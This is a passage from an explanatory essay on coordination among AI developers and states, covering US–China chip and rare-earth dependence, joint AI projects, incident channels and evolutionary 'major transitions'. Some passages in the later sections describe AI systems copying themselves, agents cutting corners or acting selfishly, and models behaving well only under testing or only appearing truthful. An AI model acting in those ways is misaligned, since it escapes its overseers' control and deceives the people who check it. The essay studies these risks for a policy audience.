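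Acting alone is much easier to defend. Since 1919 the Supreme Court has recognized that a business may generally choose its own customers and refuse to supply those that break its announced terms. A cloud company could require safety audits in its standard contract, and an insurer could require them before offering cover. This is also closer to how soybeans behave, since each plant cuts off its own failing nodules independently of the others. But a supplier that was the only one to require audits might lose the contract to one that didn't. Congress could remove the temptation to drop audits by making every large supplier require them, and the rule would then reach labs that had never joined a coalition.

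## Rival states: dependence, joint projects and the United States and China

An American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so a limit on every frontier lab would need an agreement between states. As with companies, it matters whether the states supply each other with things that are hard to make at home, whether either can leave, and whether each gains when the other does well. In 1950 France proposed to deliberately tie its heavy industry to West Germany's.

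### The European Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and West German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870, and armies needed coal and steel to make weapons. Schuman said that pooling the two industries would make another war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible." Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also joined, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952.

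France and West Germany each had something the other wanted. French steel mills needed coking coal from Germany's Ruhr valley, and West Germany wanted an end to the occupying powers' limits on its steel industry. But the two countries also competed to sell steel.

Firms and governments kept their mines and mills, but the six countries abolished tariffs and quotas on coal and steel among themselves and let the High Authority regulate the common market. It could tax production, lend money for new plant, block mergers and fine firms that broke the rules, and a new court heard disputes. The Authority had less power over governments, since two-thirds of them had to approve before it could withhold money from one. During a coal glut in 1959 it asked for power to limit production, and the governments refused. The treaty ran for 50 years and had no exit clause.

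France and Germany have not fought since, but scholars disagree about how much credit the Community deserves. American troops were in West Germany throughout, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Josef Joffe argued in 1984 that American protection made cooperation possible, because France no longer had to fear German strength. Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), put more weight on the institutions and described how businesses, unions and political parties began to take their demands to the new authority.

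Both forces acted on the same countries at the same time, so this case alone can't show how much each mattered. Greece and Turkey offer a rough comparison. They joined NATO in 1952 and also had American protection, but they pooled nothing similar, and they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. Protection did not prevent that crisis, though Greece and Turkey differ from France and Germany in many other ways. The United States and China would have to cooperate without such protection, because no outside state could guarantee the safety of either against the other.

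### Chips for rare earths

The United States and China already depend on each other, though nobody planned it. American companies design the best AI chips, and the American government can restrict much of the rest of the supply chain, including factories and toolmakers abroad, because they use American technology. China dominates the rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined about 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94 per cent of the strongest common type of magnet. The lithography machines that ASML makes for chip factories contain rare-earth magnets, though China cannot buy the most advanced of these machines. China also accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing by value.

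Both governments have restricted what they sell, often in answer to each other.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips and chip-making tools |
| August 2023 | China | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| December 2024 | China | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after new American chip controls |
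| April 2025 | China | Requires licences for seven rare earths, after American tariff increases |
| October 2025 | China | Announces much wider rare-earth controls, then suspends them as part of a trade truce |
| December 2025 | United States | Agrees to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |

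The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, China has extended its suspension of some rare-earth controls until that month, although Washington says Beijing has not kept its promise to ease supplies. China threatened countermeasures against the November rule, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that bringing back the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce.

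A chip shortage does damage more slowly than a magnet shortage. If China could no longer buy American chips, the ones it already had would keep working, and the harm would come with the next generation of AI models. A magnet shortage can stop a factory within weeks. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. China's threat to withhold magnets is therefore more useful in a short dispute, while the American threat to withhold chips is more useful in a long competition.

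### Why leverage drives partners apart

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn trade into power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, often because the biggest supplier is also the cheapest or the most useful. A state whose laws reach a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

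Using a chokepoint, or even threatening to, gives the other side a reason to end its dependence. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country 200 and building its own supply would cost 30. If the country thinks a cut-off has a 5 per cent chance of happening, its expected loss is 10, which is less than the cost of building, so it keeps buying. If a threat raises that chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss rises to 40 and the country starts to build. The threat then works only until the new supply is ready.

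A country that can't build an alternative in time may resort to force. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that trade discourages war only while states expect the trade to continue. In 1941 Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When the Americans cut it off, Japan's leaders decided to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and attacked Pearl Harbor. The parallel is loose because China has other ways to get computing power, but Japan's case is a reason not to assume that more dependence always makes a rivalry safer.

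### How far each side has escaped

According to VOA's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман*, independent analysts, including the research group Epoch AI, put China's best AI chips three to five years behind American ones, but its models are only months behind. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, attributes the smaller gap in models partly to Chinese developers' access to American chips. Some of those chips were in other countries. The November rule covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, and some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

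The rule could slow the leading Chinese developers considerably. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu may not release its next flagship model, due in November, until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, its major releases could be more than a year apart instead of about six months. Analysts told Lin that Huawei's chips might fill part of the gap by 2027.

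Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced chips that the United States will license for them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is holding back to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now to become harder to threaten later.

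Chip-making tools are a harder problem for China, but the United States cannot cut off the supply alone. A bill in Congress could force foreign companies such as ASML to stop supplying and servicing equipment in China, according to UA.News' *США та ЄС відновлять переговори щодо Китаю*. The Dutch foreign minister opposes the bill and says his country should decide its own export controls, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

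The United States lost its rare-earth industry much as the Black Queen hypothesis describes. The Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source, stopped mining in 2002, partly because China sold the same metals for less. Unlike *Buchnera*, the United States can buy back what it lost. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the mine's owner, MP Materials, and to guarantee a minimum price for its products for ten years. The company expects to open a second magnet factory in 2028. Replacing China's refining of the scarcer heavy rare earths will probably take longer, because China does nearly all of it.

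The United States and China each supply things the other needs, and both are spending heavily to reduce that dependence. Their AI developers sell substitutes for each other's products, and neither government counts the other's success as its own. Bessent, for example, calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the race model, that attitude counts as high enmity, which leads both sides to take more risks.

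### Building one system together

Several researchers have proposed that states share the AI itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but CERN publishes its results and doesn't stop anyone else from studying particles.

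In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar looked at a different model, the satellite consortium Intelsat. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 to build one global communications network. Each member's ownership and voting shares were roughly proportional to its expected use, and the American member began with 61 per cent. An AI programme like this would let the United States lead while giving its partners a share in the result.

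Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would leave each country with its own developers. Member countries would regulate frontier AI to common standards, share its benefits with one another and withhold the necessary chips from countries that refused to join.

| Plan | Who would own the result | Who could leave | How members would find secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational laboratory | All members jointly | Any member with enough chips and trained staff | Inspecting data centres worldwide |
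| Single joint programme | Members, by investment | The largest member most easily | Inspecting data centres and tracking chip sales |
| Shared benefits | Each developer, with members sharing gains | Any country with its own frontier lab | National regulators and tracking chip sales |

A state might leave any version of a joint AI project. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is one of the few large technical projects to include both the United States and China. The United States left in 1998, during the design phase, and rejoined in 2003. Under the present agreement, a member other than the host can leave after ten years but must still pay its share of the construction cost. These terms work for ITER because a departing member can't take the reactor with it, but a state that left an AI project could take its researchers and perhaps a copy of the weights.

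Detecting secret work depends mostly on knowing where the chips are. In a method Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would check a random sample against the developer's records. If a secret project used 1 per cent of a country's chips, checking 300 chips would catch at least one of the project's chips about 95 per cent of the time.

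But this calculation covers only chips on the inspectors' list. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers had probably brought computers with Nvidia chips into China through other suppliers. Those chips would not be on any list, so an agreement would have to start by counting chips at the factory. This is possible because few companies make them, but as China's chipmaking advances, foreign inspectors would have to visit more factories each year.

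In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, but it would give up its own bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed over this disagreement about the order of steps. A country that leads in AI would likewise prefer to keep its lead until it could check on its rivals, while they would see inspection as a way to keep them behind.

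Security officials also object that a shared project would give foreign staff access to the weights. American companies already accuse Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs without permission, and the US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the sanctions have no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. However, one well-guarded site might be easier to protect than half a dozen companies.

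Concentration of power is the more serious objection, because it would apply even if security were perfect. Whoever controlled the world's only frontier project would have no competitor to expose their mistakes or limit how they used the system. Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered a merger of Western projects in 2024 and tentatively concluded, mainly for this reason, that it would do more harm than good. A project with several governments on its board would be safer than one under a single president, provided that each government could block the use of the system against it. But vetoes slow decisions, and a member that was repeatedly outvoted or blocked would have more reason to leave.

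### The United States–China dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these plans propose. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

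In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials at trade talks in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the AI part of the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Keeping the subjects separate makes it easier to talk, but neither side can then offer chips or rare earths in return for safety commitments.

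Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The White House text gave no start date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the text also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

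An incident channel would mainly prevent mistaken retaliation. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have no quick way to tell an accident from an attack, a problem the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A call from Washington would help only if Washington knew about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. California already requires such reports, but Congress has passed no equivalent law.

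In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November US-China session on AI to cover a common scale of risks, the scope and deadlines for reporting incidents, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would be hard to hold either country to a spoken understanding that only one of them has described.

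The officials' dialogue was a separate event, which the two countries had set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December neither government was known to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it achieved.

Several experts doubt that these talks will lead to much more. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit may have achieved close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He added that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump agreed to the talks partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. That still seems consistent with the ant queens' rule that a likely winner has less reason to share, because an incident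 channel requires the leader to give up almost nothing, whereas a limit on development would require it to give up part of its lead. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for a global agreement that humans must always keep control. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

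- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day, according to Ya Libnan. Independent checks would go further than the incident channel between the United States and China, which covers only what has already gone wrong. But the guardrails don't provide for a body with powers like those of the High Authority, which could fine a steel company in any member country without asking its government. Britain can offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute but has no chokepoint to use against a state that refuses.

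The United States and China, the two states that matter most, want different kinds of agreement. In September Trump told the United Nations (UN) that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted reasonable rules and would work on them together (The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). China is willing to talk to Washington but wants the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Their shared membership of the G20 may be the best argument for the compact, because the G20 is neither a UN body nor a private arrangement between the two countries.

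The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* reports that more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures before the UN meeting, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. Britain didn't sign either, and a former minister, Darren Jones, suggested that it wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because its institute has special access to American models. Staying out may have made Britain a more acceptable broker to Trump, but it also left the compact without an obvious first group of members.

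The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham said waiting until then would be too slow. His government plans to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

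## Whether human groups and AI systems make such transitions at all

Companies and states consist of people who, unlike cells, can resign, emigrate or vote their leaders out. Biologists disagree about whether any human group has ever gone through a major transition. Some who doubt it think people might still go through one with AI systems.

### Human societies

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologists who introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995, included human societies in their original list of eight. They mainly looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information, and language is such a change. West and colleagues count only transitions that produce a new kind of individual, so they leave language out, and in their table human societies fail both conditions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* likewise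 finds that people have not been integrated into a higher-level individual.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "major transition" means. But some biologists think human groups are at least on the way to becoming individuals. In 2007 Stephen Stearns asked whether humans are stalled partway through a transition from individual to group. The answer depends on whether natural selection acts mainly on people or on their groups. If we are stalled, we will not necessarily complete the transition, since slime moulds also stopped partway through theirs.

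Simon Powers, Carel van Schaik and Laurent Lehmann argued in 2016 that institutions produced the last major transition, to large-scale societies. These institutions are rules that people negotiate, such as those for sharing irrigation water. Good rules benefit both the people who follow them and the people who punish rule-breakers, so large numbers of strangers can cooperate. This standard for a major transition is less strict than the one West and colleagues use. A farmer whose village cuts off his water is worse off, but he can still move and raise his children elsewhere.

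Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, address the condition of mutual dependence more closely. They define social ratcheting as the point beyond which specialists can no longer make their products alone, as with engineers building a space station. They prefer to compare human specialists with the unrelated partners that formed the first complex cells, rather than with ants and bees, because humans have no sterile castes and live among many non-relatives.

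Their main evidence is a simulation of 300 people in 15 groups. Each person started with eight tools, two from each of four lines of technology. People paired up and tried to combine their tools, and the biggest advances required tools from two different lines. When people had unlimited memories and didn't teach anyone else, technology reached stage 3 after 150 rounds. When they could remember only eight tools but taught their neighbours, it reached stage 12 in some groups. People in that version also became the most specialized. A person and their direct contacts together knew less than a quarter of the population's tools, compared with more than half in every other version.

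The simulation shows how limited memory could encourage specialization, but it assumes that combining different technologies is beneficial. Nobody in it is born or dies, so it can't show whether a specialist cut off from the others could still reproduce. Real specialists also depend on a type of partner more than on a particular group. A programmer needs farmers but can get food from any of them, whereas a mitochondrion needs the cell it lives in.

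In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) introduce a collection of papers that use other criteria. In one of these, *Human societal development*, Carmel considers population size, specialization and how inseparable people have become over the past 12,000 years. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod argue that human culture has undergone a transition, but the unit in their account is a set of traditions, such as a way of making stone tools, rather than a group of people.

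In the collection's final piece, Daniel McShea gives four reasons to doubt that human groups make such transitions. A person can belong to a company, a church and a nation at once, whereas a cell belongs to one body. Societies mostly succeed by lasting or growing rather than by reproducing, and only differences in reproduction produce the complex adaptations of a true individual. Human specialists differ mainly in behaviour and can usually retrain. Finally, the parts of a new individual tend to become simpler, and there is little sign that people have. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, count human culture as a major transition but also observe that the parts become simpler over time. This makes McShea's last objection hard for supporters of the idea to dismiss.

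### A company whose staff can resign

A company fails the test of mutual dependence fairly clearly. An engineer who resigns can use her skills to do the same job for a competitor. Whole divisions can leave too. eBay bought the payments company PayPal in 2002 and spun it off in 2015, and PayPal was soon worth more than eBay. Part of a liver can't leave a body and grow a new one, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a rival to it.

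Mutual dependence requires a company and its parts to depend on each other, but the dependence can be one-sided. Some parts could not survive alone, such as a factory that makes one component for one product. In other cases, the company may depend on its staff more than they depend on it, as OpenAI did in 2023 when most of its employees threatened to leave.

Companies also have too much internal conflict. Suppose an engineer owns 0.01 per cent of her company and can earn a $10,000 bonus by releasing a product early. If the early release later costs the company $1 million, her share of the loss is only $100. Companies limit such conflicts with contracts, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Honeybee workers similarly destroy eggs laid by other workers. West and colleagues describe this as so effective that natural selection selects against workers laying at all. But unlike a honeybee worker,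 who cannot leave and found her own hive, a frustrated employee can leave and start a company.

In Wilmsen and Kost's scheme, a company is therefore closest to the slime-mould slug, a type V unit. Two AI labs can commit to a pact by contract without being organisms, but they cannot bind every researcher who might leave to start a third lab.

### Merging with AI

In 2023 the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people are unlikely to become like bees in a hive but could merge with AI. If a society required everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device ran a copy of the parents' algorithms, children would inherit both parts of the combination of person and device. Natural selection could then act on the pair if some combinations led to more children, even though neither partner evolved to reproduce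 with the other. Rainey calls outside help like the society's requirement "scaffolding".

He illustrated scaffolding with two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. His colleagues grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the mixtures and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance of red and green, both strains persisted.

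Outside selection can keep two partners together even when one would otherwise replace the other, as the sorting machine did in Giger's fungus experiment. But the red and green strains had not come to need each other. Rainey expects, based on mathematical models, that they eventually would. Applying this to families that pass AI from parent to child is conjecture. No society does this, and an inherited model would be decades out of date, though a child might inherit the parents' data and settings.

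Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked whether people's growing dependence on AI could lead the two to merge. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarizes the signs of this that they already see. AI influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. People also rely on AI for memory and decisions, which could in time produce the simplification that McShea found missing. In one possible future, humans would supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

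These are signs of influence and dependence, but none shows a person and an AI system reproducing as a unit. The institute calls the idea speculative. Its later summary, *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, says that human–AI systems would still have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a more general process in which something a lineage has produced becomes part of what it passes on. He has no clear example of a species and its tools completing such a transition. The nearest biological evidence concerns cells. Contagious cancers, such as the Tasmanian devil's, began as the animals' own cells. In bacterial experiments, mutants that at first exploited simple groups of cells later helped those groups reproduce, much as eggs do for an animal.

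He describes three ways in which AI might become involved in human evolution:

| Form of AI | What reproduces | Closest thing today |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | Only people | Language models that companies keep retraining |
| AI that copies itself | People and AI, separately at first | Digital organisms in research software |
| AI inherited by children | A person and an AI system together | Parents passing on devices, subscriptions and data |

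Infrastructure could change which people have the most children, but it would not by itself create a new individual. Self-copying AI might create one if it became a lasting partner to humans, as the bacterium that became the mitochondrion did to its host cell. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for his new kind of transition. He also warns that humans might end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but controlled by the AI. He calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative, which is more cautious than his 2023 claim that some such transitions could be imminent.

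Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn specifically about AI that evolves. Evolution requires copying, which some AI systems can already do. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, given suitable software tools, had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. For evolution to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on and that affected how many further copies they made.

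### Companies that copy themselves

Rainey's idea might apply to companies sooner than to families. Companies vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce, because a second copy of a company needs new staff who take years to train. If an AI system held the company's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. Rainey suggests that competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. He expects these companies to choose and keep staff who comply with the system's routines.

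Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, adds that sufficiently advanced companies of this kind could outcompete those staffed only by humans. Members of the advanced companies would then gain more by staying and depend more on one another. The argument is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary.

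Fast-food chains give a reason to doubt that companies make major transitions. They have copied themselves for decades by giving each new restaurant the same manual and new staff, but those staff are no closer to being parts of an organism than other companies' employees. AI could copy skilled judgement that no manual can capture, so it might spread this way of growing to many more industries. To make a major transition, though, a company would still need something to stop people leaving.

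All these proposals join people or companies to their AI systems. None joins one company to a competitor.

### Competition between the new units

Mergers in biology have usually moved competition up a level rather than ending it. Animals still compete, for example, although the cells within each animal mostly stopped competing with one another. In a blog post on Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) similarly concludes that competition between cultures could become accelerating competition between combinations of cultures and AI.

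Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses the Price equation, a general description of how selection changes a trait, to separate competition between companies from competition inside them:

average growth × change in the average trait = selection between companies + average selection within companies.

Suppose two companies each run 100 AI agents. In the careful company 20 of them cut corners, and in the careless company 60 do, so the overall share is 40 per cent. Each company makes 20 per cent more copies of the agents that cut corners, because they finish sooner. If customers cannot tell the companies apart, the overall share rises to about 44 per cent. If customers prefer the careful company and only that company expands by half, the share stays at about 40 per cent, because selection between the companies contributes −0.044 and selection within them +0.048, which almost cancel.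 If only the careless company expands by half, the share rises to nearly 49 per cent. Closer unions between companies and their AI could therefore make safety better or worse, depending on which companies win customers and investment.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favor AI agents that tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection occurs when systems differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others, and he argues that AI meets all three conditions. He expects companies and armies to hand more decisions to whichever agents work best, because those that don't will lose to rivals that do. Selfish agents can have an advantage here. For example, an agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never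 to break it. A careful developer cannot stop this alone, because less careful competitors will still build such agents.

As historical evidence, Hendrycks argues that developers have repeatedly given up safety for performance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which can do far more but are much harder to understand. This shows that competition can make AI less transparent, but Hendrycks supports his claim that selfish systems spread more than obedient ones only with theory and a scenario he calls speculative.

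Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2024 that AI development is more like domestication, because people decide which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and within decades many of the foxes sought human company. OpenAI made a similar choice when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

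Domestication has limits, though, because a developer may not know whether a model behaves well only during tests, whereas a breeder can see whether a fox bites. Hendrycks points out that training can reward a system for appearing useful or truthful when it isn't. A company also selects for obedience to itself, which doesn't protect its competitors or the public. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous, so much of their dispute with him is about how much competition limits the choices of the people in charge. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle he fears, which means his prediction of what will happen without a pact between developers is also an argument for making one.

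Selection should be weaker among frontier developers than among the many businesses that use their models, because the developers are few and rarely fail. Chance therefore plays a large part in which of them succeed, as it does in the small populations of bacteria that live inside aphids. But rivalry can still intensify without natural selection, because managers watch their competitors and copy what works.

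The frontier labs may also be the closest existing example of Rainey's new kind of transition. Anthropic's own product, Claude, already writes most of the company's code. Anthropic could still build a new model without Claude, though more slowly. If its engineers lost the skills to do so, the company and its AI would each need the other to produce the next generation.

Such a lab would be harder to slow down, because pausing AI use in research would stop nearly all of its work. It would also have fewer employees who could object. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to introduce while labs can still do research without their newest models.
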